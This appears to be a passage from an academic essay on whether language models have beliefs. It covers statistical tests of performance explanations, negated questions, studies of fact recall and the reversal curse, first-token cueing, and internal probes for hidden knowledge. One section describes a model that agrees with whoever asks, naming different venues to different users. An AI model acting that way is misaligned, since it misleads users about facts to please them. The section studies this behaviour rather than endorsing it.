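| Has no belief, says yes 50% of the time | 0.5 | 1.1% |

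The hypotheses with a 0.6 chance of a yes fit equally well, and adding more wordings would not change that. They differ in what counts as a belief and what counts as an error, but they all predict the same answers. A defender who can choose the error rate after seeing the record can therefore always maintain that the model believes *p*, and an opponent can just as easily maintain that it believes not-*p*.

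The appeal to performance can be refuted if a maximum error rate is agreed before the experiment. Suppose the agreement is that a model that believes *p* will err independently on at most 10 per cent of the wordings. The record then has a probability of at most about 2.5 in 10¹⁵, because an error rate below 10 per cent would make it even less likely. This refutes the hypothesis that the model believes *p* and errs no more often than agreed. The maximum can't come from the record itself, but an experimenter could estimate it by using the same wordings to ask about facts that the model plainly knows.

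A defender can still question whether the errors were independent. Suppose the 100 wordings consist of ten sentence constructions with ten variants each, and a construction that causes an error in one variant causes it in all ten. There are then only ten independent chances of error, and four constructions must fail to produce the recorded result. If each fails with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of exactly four failures is 210 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶, or about 1.1 per cent. This is still unlikely, but more than four trillion times as probable as when all the errors were treated as independent.

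This defense can also be refuted. It requires the errors to come in blocks, with four constructions entirely wrong and six entirely right. If every construction had four errors, the defender would have to abandon it. If the errors did come in blocks, the experimenter could then test the four troublesome constructions on other facts. Any statistical model of a single belief behind many answers also needs an assumption about how errors cluster. A defender who says only that the errors may not have been independent, without saying how, hasn't made a testable prediction.

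### Five tests for a performance explanation

Botha did not define what makes a way of protecting a claim objectionable, but a more specific account is possible for beliefs in language models. Most of the ideas in the following five tests come from the works already discussed, though no single author proposes them as a set.

1. *The factor can be identified apart from the error it explains.* This is Botha's demand for outside evidence, applied to obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf add that the obstacle has to be conceptually independent of the capacity under test, as giving a verdict on a sentence is independent of keeping track of its grammar.
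2. *The factor predicts where the errors fall.* This comes from Lakatos and from Botha's requirement of new evidence. The errors that suggested the obstacle don't count as a test of it.
3. *Removing the factor restores the answer.* Millière and Rathkopf's best cases have this form, since the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it when it has more room to compute. Firestone's infants passed a similar test when psychologists stopped relying on their hands.
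4. *The help does not supply the answer.* Hu and Levy's remark that a model can learn from the examples in a prompt is a special case of this. If a user has to mention Oasis before the model can name the band, the model's answer shows little about what it had stored.
5. *The procedure would not equally support the opposite belief.* The 60 yeses show why this matters. Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point about explanations in general, which is that one consistent with both of two rival hypotheses can't be the source of a prediction that distinguishes them.

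Labov has a rule that would help with the last of these. When people disagree about whether a sentence is acceptable, he would not count the judgments of anyone familiar with the theoretical issues. Similarly, the person who decides which questions are normal and which contain an obstacle should not know which answer would vindicate the model.

Something may really interfere with a person's answer even though the person has no correct belief for it to block. Grzankowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", and later report with confidence that "sleep" was on it. Psychologists think that the listed words activate the associated word in memory. They can identify the association beforehand and predict which word people will wrongly recall, so this explanation does well on the first two tests. But the experiment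 gives no reason to think that these people still believe, at some level, that "sleep" was missing. To support that claim, researchers would need a way of asking that removed the effect of the association and drew out the right answer.

### Letter counting

Tokenisation does well on most of the tests as an explanation of why models miscount the r's in "strawberry", if the question is whether models can count. Researchers can identify how a word is tokenised without asking the model anything, and spacing out the letters removes the obstacle but still leaves the model to do the counting. The explanation also predicts that models with different tokenisers will have trouble with different words.

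If a model still miscounts the spaced letters, a defender might reply that models are bad at counting in general. Webb and colleagues could use this to excuse failed analogies, because making an analogy is a different ability from counting. But when the task is to count letters, a model that can't count lacks the very ability being tested.

The result is different if the claim is that the model already believed that "strawberry" has three r's. Spacing out the letters lets the model work out the answer on the spot, so by the fourth test its success is no evidence that it had the belief before. Asking the model to spell the word itself and then count would be more informative, because the spelling would have to come from what it had stored. Even then, success would be better evidence of a stored spelling than of a stored belief about the number of r's.

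The fifth test matters here because the question is so well known that a model may have learned to answer "three" without counting. An experimenter can check by misspelling the word as "strawbery", which has two r's, because a model that still answers "three" is reciting the answer it learned.

### Negated questions

A model might answer yes both when a user asks whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk (*p*) and when a user asks whether it is *false* that they did. Someone who thinks the model believes *p* may suggest that it overlooked the word "false". The table compares this suggestion with two others. The Haçienda, another Manchester club, stands in for any wrong answer.

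| Question | Believes it was the Boardwalk, overlooks "false" | Believes it was the Haçienda, understands "false" | No belief, always answers yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the first gig at the Boardwalk? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was the first gig at the Haçienda? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it false that it was at the Boardwalk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it false that it was at the Haçienda? | No | No | Yes |

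A model that answers yes to both questions about the Boardwalk may be overlooking the word "false", or it may agree to everything. If it overlooks "false", it should make a new mistake by answering no when a user asks whether it is false that the gig was at the Haçienda, whereas a model that agrees to everything would answer yes.

A model that believes the truth but misses the negation gives the same answers to the negated questions as one that believes the falsehood and reads them correctly. An experimenter who asked only those questions could therefore support either belief by choosing whether to assume that the model misses the negation. The affirmative questions distinguish the two cases, unless someone can show that the model has trouble with affirmative questions, which would be strange to propose without evidence.

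To test separately whether the model has trouble with the word "false", the experimenter could, for example, state in the prompt that a box is red and then ask whether it is false that the box is red. The model doesn't have to recall a fact, so a wrong answer must come from how it handles the question. To remove the difficulty, the experimenter could ask whether Oasis played their first gig somewhere other than the Boardwalk. This has the same correct answer as asking whether it is false that they played it there, but avoids the word "false". It is best to avoid questions such as "Didn't Oasis start at the Boardwalk?", because even people disagree about what a plain "no" to them means.

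### A model that agrees with whoever asks

A model may name the Boardwalk to a user who thinks Oasis started there and the Haçienda to a user who prefers that answer. The tendency to agree is easy to establish separately, for instance by asking about matters of taste and varying the opinion the user expresses. It also predicts which users will get the wrong answer. One can remove its effect by asking a question that names neither club.

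If the model reliably answers "the Boardwalk" to neutral questions, the performance explanation is well supported. If its neutral answers vary, it has no consistent answer, apart from agreeing with users, that we could call its belief. Its correct answer to the user who already favoured the Boardwalk isn't evidence of such a belief, because that user supplied the answer and the model agreed in the same way with the user who favoured the Haçienda.

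Agreeing with the user can also produce a record like the 60 yeses. If 60 of the wordings hinted at yes and 40 at no, a model with no view on *p* would give 60 yeses by following every hint. If the hints were split evenly, it would give 50. Suppose the model still gave 60 yeses with evenly split hints, because it followed all 50 hints towards yes but also answered yes to ten of the wordings that hinted at no. Agreeing with the user doesn't explain why all ten exceptions were yeses, so they are some evidence of a belief in *p*.

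Even if a model answers neutral questions correctly, a user's disagreement may really have changed what it believed for the rest of the conversation. One way to check is to give the model a later task in the same conversation where the user's opinion matters less, such as writing a history of Manchester venues for somebody else. If the model again names the Boardwalk as the site of Oasis's debut, it was probably just being agreeable when it changed its answer.

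### The same discipline for sceptics

Sceptics can protect their position in much the same way, by explaining every success as mimicry. When a model answers a question correctly, they reply that it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues object that this explanation applies equally to any output. They compare it to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which can account for any behaviour after the fact but doesn't help predict it.

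Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story that psychologists use to test children. A character looks for an object where she left it, not knowing that someone has moved it. If a model gets such stories right because it can represent what other people believe, it should also manage other tasks that depend on this ability. We can't tell whether it will from the fact that it predicts words. A sceptic could answer that the mimicry view does predict that small changes to the story will make the model fail. They reply that this prediction comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model that predicts the next word may or may not do this.

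The specific hypothesis can be tested by applying the five tests in reverse. A sceptic who thinks the model has only memorised a string about Oasis and the Boardwalk should have some evidence of memorisation besides the right answer. Finding the string in the training data would help, though companies rarely disclose that data. The sceptic should also be able to predict which wordings the model will fail on. The model should stop answering correctly when the familiar wording is changed, and the change shouldn't introduce a new difficulty, as the shuffled alphabets may have done in the dispute over analogies. Finally, the argument shouldn't work equally well against people. We can explain human behaviour at one level in terms of neurons without showing that humans have no beliefs, so a sceptic who thinks matrix multiplication shows that models have none has to explain the difference.

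Mimicry is sometimes the right explanation for a model's success. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't do sums missing from the table. If it could add new numbers by a general method, they would call it competent even if no human adds that way. They complain that researchers who study language models readily ask whether a model succeeded without competence but hardly ever ask whether it failed despite having it.

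### Would people pass?

One might object that tests this strict would leave people with hardly any beliefs, or that applying them only to machines is unfair. People often contradict themselves, and we attribute beliefs to them without running five tests first.

The best reply is that these tests apply only when someone excuses inconsistent answers as failures of performance. A person whose answers are consistent needs no such excuse, so there is nothing to test. People who do need one often pass easily. Someone who misses the error in the question about Moses can usually name Noah when asked who built the ark, a question that doesn't supply the name. We also rarely have to show from scratch that something impaired a person's performance, whereas someone defending a language model does.

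When people fail the tests, we become less sure what they believe. Schwitzgebel's Ellen states one rule about Spanish nouns and follows another, and there is no obstacle we could remove to reveal her real opinion. The same is true of a model in her position. After a failed test, the wrong answers still count as evidence against the belief, though they don't prove that it is absent. Under Cohen's argument, by contrast, we would have excused errors of reasoning as failures of performance before anyone had looked for an obstacle.

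Millière and Rathkopf's warning about standards that no non-human system could meet still matters, and asking how a person would do in the same position is a reasonable safeguard. The tests have a drawback even when applied to people. Someone may have a memory so deeply buried that no question will ever bring it back. The tests can't distinguish such a memory from one that is gone, so they wouldn't support the claim that the person still has the belief. That seems acceptable, because if the claim were wrong, nobody could ever find out.

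## Facts a model stores but fails to recall

A fact that a model recalls for one prompt but not another is easier to study than one that no prompt can elicit. To find out how common this inconsistency is, Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI ten questions about each of 2,150 facts and graded more than four million answers.

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which were very probably in the models' training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and searched the web to remove ambiguous ones. If all the strongest models failed a question, the researchers checked the underlying fact by hand.

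### Either of two tests, or all four

One of the facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the group Friends Again. To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. They also try the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Both tests recreate the setting in which the model probably learned the fact. The text is usually about 100 words long and doesn't contain the answer. A model passes a test if most of its gradable answers are right, and the researchers define a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests.

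The knowledge test leaves out the text. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, and two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The researchers asked each model the knowledge questions both with and without letting it write out its reasoning first. They never allowed reasoning in the encoding tests, because a model might then work out a fact it had not stored. They used the results to sort the facts into five profiles, shown here for four of the models.

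| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with reasoning | Encodes the fact but knows it only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
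| Inference without encoding | Knows the fact with reasoning, despite failing both encoding tests | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95 per cent. Without reasoning, however, Gemini encodes but fails to recall 26 per cent of all the facts, and GPT-5 encodes but fails to recall 34 per cent. Reasoning lowers these figures to 11 and 12 per cent. Gemini does not encode about one in eight of the facts it still fails to recall with reasoning, and for GPT-5 the share is about one in four.

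Calderon and colleagues also conclude from the Gemma models that a larger model stores more facts but is not necessarily better at retrieving them. The share of recall failures does rise with size, from 13 to 32 per cent, but larger models also encode more facts that they could fail to recall. The smallest Gemma directly recalls about 6 per cent of the facts it encodes and the largest about 47 per cent, so retrieval seems to improve with size as well.

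### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues ranked the Wikipedia pages by views and compared facts from the most popular fifth with facts from the least popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to the model's failure to store the facts.

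Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded and both reversed questions for 74 per cent. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. When the questions came with four options, nine models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

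Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reversed questions and by 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of only 2 points between the two. Models specially trained in reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they encoded but did not directly know, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded.

None of these facts takes several steps to work out, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. The specially trained models became more consistently right when they reasoned, which lucky hits from more varied guesses would not explain. The Gemma models, which had no such training, were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right when prompted to reason, but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

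### A gap that the definitions produce by themselves

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four tests in a separate set. This difference alone can create a large gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. Suppose that storage and access don't differ, and that a model passes each of the six tests independently with a probability of 0.8. It would then be expected to encode 96% of facts but know only about 41%.

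- It fails both encoding tests with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it encodes 96 per cent of the facts.
- It passes all four knowledge tests with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so it knows 41 per cent.

More than half of the facts would look stored but inaccessible, although the original text made no question easier.

Under these assumptions, GPT-5 would need to pass each test with a probability of about 0.78 to encode 95.3 per cent of the facts, and it would then know only 38 per cent. It actually knew 61.8 per cent without reasoning, so its results on different tests of the same fact must tend to agree. This is unsurprising if some facts are easier than others.

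Suppose a model passes every test on half of the facts, and passes each test on the other half with a probability of 0.7. It then encodes 95.5 per cent of the facts and knows 62 per cent, almost exactly like GPT-5. Two adjustable numbers can fit nearly any two percentages, so the match is no evidence that GPT-5 works this way. But it does mean that these percentages can't establish that GPT-5 stores more than it can access.

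The finding about rare facts has the same weakness. Pass probabilities of about 0.93 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones would roughly reproduce Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates. If the tests were independent, the model would recall about 75 per cent of the popular facts and 35 per cent of the rare ones. This 40-point gap is nearly twice the one Calderon and colleagues observed, even though the calculation assumes no special difficulty in retrieving rare facts.

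Other findings are harder to explain this way. For GPT-5, 0.2 per cent of facts were known but not encoded. If the tests were independent and equally hard, the figure would be 1.6 per cent, and the version with easy and hard facts still gives 1.1 per cent. The lower observed figure is a small sign that the Wikipedia text makes a fact easier to produce.

The difference between direct and reversed questions is stronger evidence. There are equal numbers of each, with the same pass mark, so the definitions favour neither. The definitions also can't explain why the difference disappears in multiple choice.

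The effect of reasoning falls in between. In the simple case, whether a fact passes an encoding test would be unrelated to whether reasoning helps the model recall it, yet reasoning recovered far more of the encoded facts than of the others. But if difficulty varies by degrees, the facts that fail both encoding tests will tend to be the hardest, and reasoning should help least with those anyway.

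A fairer comparison would use an encoding test and a knowledge test with the same answer. Two of the questions about Paterson come close to this, since one follows the Wikipedia text, the other is asked directly, and they differ in little else. If a model passed the first much more often than the second, the definitions could not explain the gap.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues named models' trouble with reversed questions in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), well before Calderon and colleagues tested it. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33 per cent of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name her son when given her name.

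Berglund and colleagues considered a performance explanation. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and the model may have applied this too widely. They therefore tested the first Llama models before any such training, and those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Their other experiment used invented people, so the models could not have seen the facts before. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that they trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. When they then gave a model the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. If the model had stored the fact but could not quite retrieve it, the right name should have been at least slightly more probable. For facts that a model has seen in only one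 order, it seems more accurate to say that the model has no link from the description to the name than that it fails to recall one.

Later work points to the order of the training text as a cause of reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models that failed on reversed questions understood what it means for one relation to be the inverse of another. Training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50 per cent on reversed tasks by changing its training data. Because these improvements came from further or different training, they don't show that the original models had stored the reversed fact but could not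 recall it.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what changes inside a model when training overcomes the reversal curse. They hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in, so a model sometimes had to use the end of a sentence to predict its beginning. Most facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. On the invented celebrities, one model answered 86 per cent of reversed questions correctly and another 45 per cent, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in the sentence, so that no model had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero.

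Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart. Given the change in activations from one fact to another, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a more complicated link might exist. On this reading, training added entries for the reversed facts without making the original entries any easier to search in reverse.

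Most language models predict text from left to right, but this doesn't fully explain why they fail on reversed questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that diffusion language models, which fill in gaps in any order, can fail on them too. It distinguishes whether a fact is available in a model from whether a particular question can retrieve it. A model may be able to work in both directions in general and still fail to use a newly added fact when a question reverses the direction in which the fact was stated.

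These experiments weaken Calderon and colleagues' argument that a model must have an association in both directions if it recognises the answer to a reversed multiple-choice question. A model that sees Oasis among four bands doesn't need a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. It can start from each band and check which one leads to the Boardwalk, just as someone with four names and an ordinary phone book can find out who has a certain number. The options can also make the answer easier to guess. For example, Friends Again is one of the wrong options in a question about the band that Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, so a model can rule it out.

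The encoding tests leave the same gap because they test only for the name that comes second in the Wikipedia text. The researchers made no reversed versions, since the text would often have contained the answer. So a model that encodes the fact about Oasis may have stored only the link from the band to the club, and it could fail the reversed question because it never stored the link from the club to the band.

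The improvement with reasoning is better evidence for a performance explanation, because the model has to come up with the name Oasis by itself. Perhaps it lists Manchester bands and checks where each one started, which would use only the link from band to club. Even so, it would be using a stored fact in a new way, as people do when they search their memory for a word ending in "mt".

### Supplying the first token

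Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to find where in an answer recall fails. They began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For "Paris", that token might be "P" or the whole word, depending on how the model divides up text. They used three collections of English trivia and search questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the first token would be the entire answer.

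The first token corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 per cent of the errors in each of 16 open models, which ranged from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. It corrected between 40 and 50 per cent in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4 per cent of them in Llama 3.1 70B to 37 per cent in the smallest model.

The improvement depends on which token the researchers supply. A random token lowered the accuracy of every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, Sok and colleagues also tried the wrong token to which the model had assigned the highest probability. Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points, whereas the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. A neutral opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference.

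But a good hint helps even someone who doesn't know the answer. Sok and colleagues give the example of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics. A person told that it begins with P can guess Paris without remembering anything about those Games. In English the first token is three or four characters long on average, and longer tokens brought larger gains. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest, as one would expect if part of the benefit comes from the hint.

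To provide further evidence of storage, Sok and colleagues let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times. The first token corrected about 60 per cent of the errors on questions that a model got right at least once this way, compared with 27 to 34 per cent of the errors on other questions. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the model encodes the fact, though it may be a lucky guess. They attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, who used a much stricter one. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without any reasoning and required most answers to be right.

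### Crossed cues

Sok and colleagues designed a better control to separate storage from guessing. They took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired those that asked for the same type of thing, such as a place. They then gave each question its own first token on one trial and its partner's on another, so every token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They also looked for pairs in which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand.

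Sok and colleagues found that four models continued the right token more confidently than a wrong one on 60 to 67 per cent of questions, where chance would give 50. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured particular tokens as it completed the answer. If the token were only a hint, a model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics should continue "L" into "London" as confidently as it continues "P" into "Paris".

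The models changed their original answer about as often for a wrong token as for a right one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74 per cent of these questions when given the right token and 78 per cent when given the wrong one. So when a model drops a wrong answer and completes the right one, that doesn't by itself show that it had the right one stored. Only the difference in confidence suggests that it had some relevant information.

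That difference is real but modest. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and chose at random on the rest, a preference of 60 to 67 per cent would mean it recognised the right start on only a fifth to a third of all the questions. The control can't identify which ones. The information may also be less than the full fact, since a loose association between Paris and 1900 would be enough to make the model more confident.

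A search that did not use the right answer was much less successful. For each question, Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 starting letters and digits, then picked the one the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose only from 50 to 52.2 per cent, although the 36 candidates included a correct answer for 64.2 per cent of questions. On questions where the model had started wrongly, it was more confident after the right character than after a typical alternative in 83 per cent of cases. But it was more confident after the right character than after its own wrong start in only 40 per cent, so on many of these questions choosing by confidence favours the wrong answer.

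### How the explanations fare on the five tests

The direction of a question does well as a performance factor on the first two tests. The order of the names in the Wikipedia text determines the direction before any model answers, and the direction predicts where errors will fall. Rarity is just as easy to identify beforehand, but the definitions would also produce the pattern of errors it predicts.

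A wrong first token is a much weaker explanation for failed recall. An answer that starts wrongly is usually wrong, so the first token shows where the error appears but not what caused it. Sok and colleagues found that models are most uncertain at the first token, and that this uncertainty predicts errors moderately well. But a model that had never stored the fact would also be uncertain there.

Reasoning does best at restoring the answer without supplying it, because the model uses the same parameters and receives no part of the answer. The Wikipedia text gives the model a good deal of related information, the first token gives it part of the answer, and multiple choice gives it the whole answer along with three others.

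Cueing with the first token fails the last test on its own, because a wrong token draws out a wrong answer just as readily. To show that a model secretly believes the 1900 Olympics were in London, someone could supply "L" and get "London". The crossed cues correct for this, but only on average over many questions.

Calderon and colleagues' profiles have a similar bias, because only correct answers count as encoded. If a model completed the Wikipedia text with the wrong bassist every time, Calderon and colleagues would record an encoding failure, although the model may have stored a false belief. If it completed the text with Paterson but answered every plain question with another name, they would treat Paterson as the stored answer. That may be right, but the plain questions are closer to how people normally ask, and the model's answers to them favour the other name. A fair comparison would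 have to check whether reasoning can lead the model back to the wrong name as well as the right one.

### Whether an encoded fact is a belief

Both teams compare these failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Psychologists have studied this state experimentally since the 1960s. People in it can often describe the word's meaning and give its first letter, and hearing its first sound often brings it back. According to one hypothesis, the meaning is available but its connection to the sound is weak. Calderon and colleagues add that people often expect to recognise an answer they can't recall, much as models pick out answers they can't produce. Neither team claims that models and people share a mechanism.

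We readily attribute beliefs to a person who can't recall a name. A woman who can't think of an actor's name can usually say what films he was in and reject wrong suggestions, and she knows she hasn't found the right name. A model that names the wrong band shows none of these signs. It is more like a woman who confidently calls the actor by another man's name, and we would want to know more before deciding who she thinks he is.

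Encoding is also a weaker condition than belief. A model that can complete a Wikipedia paragraph has enough information in its parameters to continue that text, but it could also continue a passage from a well-known novel without believing that the events took place. Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests don't check whether the model represents the proposition as true or relies on it in normal conditions.

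Facts that a model recalls directly are the strongest candidates for beliefs, since they guide its answers to four plain questions in two directions. Facts that it recalls only with reasoning are good candidates too. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reason by default, so answering without reasoning is the unusual condition for them.

That leaves the 11 to 12 per cent of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode but don't know even with reasoning. This group is more mixed than the image of lost keys suggests, because it includes any encoded fact for which the model fails even one of the four questions. If a model answers both direct questions about Oasis correctly but fails a reversed one, it can use the fact in some normal conditions and may be in between believing and not believing it. If it succeeds only when given the Wikipedia text, its answers to plain questions don't support attributing the belief,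 and the case would have to rest on other evidence, such as its internal activations.

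## Correct answers found inside the model but not in its output

Even if a model answers a question wrongly every time, its activations may distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge. A model has it when a measure that uses its internal states detects correct information better than any measure that uses only its output probabilities. They tested for it by training a probe on the activations of three models.

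### Training a probe

Gekhman and colleagues started with 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly when the software always picked the most probable token. They paired each right answer with a wrong one, obtained by sampling at a high temperature until the model made a mistake. Then they ran the model on each question followed by each of its two answers and recorded the activations at one layer.

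Their probe multiplies every activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*, and score = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until right answers score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0, while the language model's own parameters stay the same. The researchers trained one probe for each layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. Given a new question and a proposed answer, the probe estimates the probability that the answer is right, but it can't come up with an answer itself.

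Training on questions the model could answer was meant to keep the probe from just learning to detect familiarity. The probe might do that if right answers came mostly from familiar subjects and wrong ones from unfamiliar subjects. Detecting familiarity wouldn't help it choose between several answers to one question.

### Scoring one question

To measure knowledge of a fact, Gekhman and colleagues take every pair made up of one right and one wrong answer to a question. The model's score, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5. Because *K* works with any way of scoring answers, they could compare the probe with three external scores, which use only output probabilities:

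- the probability that the model produces the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt proposes it.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Producing it | Adjusted for length | Calling it correct | Probe |
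|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

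Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", but "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so *K* is 3/8. When a prompt proposes the answers, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a correct ranking, and *K* is 5/8. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

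A perfect *K* can come from a fairly weak signal. The probe's score for "Volvo" is only slightly higher than its score for "BMW Group" (0.080 against 0.065). Even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5, so the probe would reject all six answers if 0.5 were the cutoff for accepting one. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so someone who knew nothing about buses could rank all eight pairs correctly by preferring answers that repeat a word from the question.

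### Answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts

The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each question has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which have roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the official answer if it hadn't come up. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand.

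The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average *K* was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, so if the external score had ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would have ranked 70 per cent correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge a proposed answer, so the models could still recognise some answers that they failed to produce.

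For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2 per cent if we count only the cases where the model also gave the official answer a probability below 1 per cent.

Luck can explain only a few of these cases. The researchers' figures for the questions about spouses imply more than 200 candidates per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. The probe also can't have learned only which answers the model tends to give. The right answers in its training were the ones the model gave most readily, so a probe that had learned only that tendency would put an answer the model never gave near the bottom of its ranking.

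The probe might also favour the added answer because it came from a database, whereas its rivals came from the model. For example, the probe might respond to whether a name belongs to a real author or company. One could test this by also adding a wrong answer from the database, such as the author of some other book. If the probe ranked that answer first just as often, the 9 per cent would not be evidence that the model encodes the correct answer.

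The probe was also unreliable. Even with the official answer always among the candidates, its top choice was right for only 32 per cent of questions, compared with 21 per cent for the model's ordinary answers. The definition of *K* averages over different wordings of a question, but the study used only one wording of each to save computing time.

### How much of the gap is already in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of the knowledge described as hidden in models isn't very hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. The model always said yes, although only half of the conclusions followed. An internal probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96 per cent of the time.

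However, the model's preference for "yes" over "no", which can be measured without a probe, was stronger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 per cent of the time. The model said yes to everything because this preference never fell far enough to favour no. When the researchers required a stronger preference before counting an answer as yes, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the output ranked conclusions correctly 98 per cent of the time and the probe 99 per cent.

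A bias towards yes can't explain the results from *Inside-Out*, though, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and raising all their scores together doesn't change that order. The relevant comparison is how well the output and the probe rank answers. On logic problems they were nearly equal at 8 billion parameters, but on factual questions Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap in two of three models of about that size. Facts may be harder for a model to express in its output than logical verdicts, or the probe may have had more clues to use.

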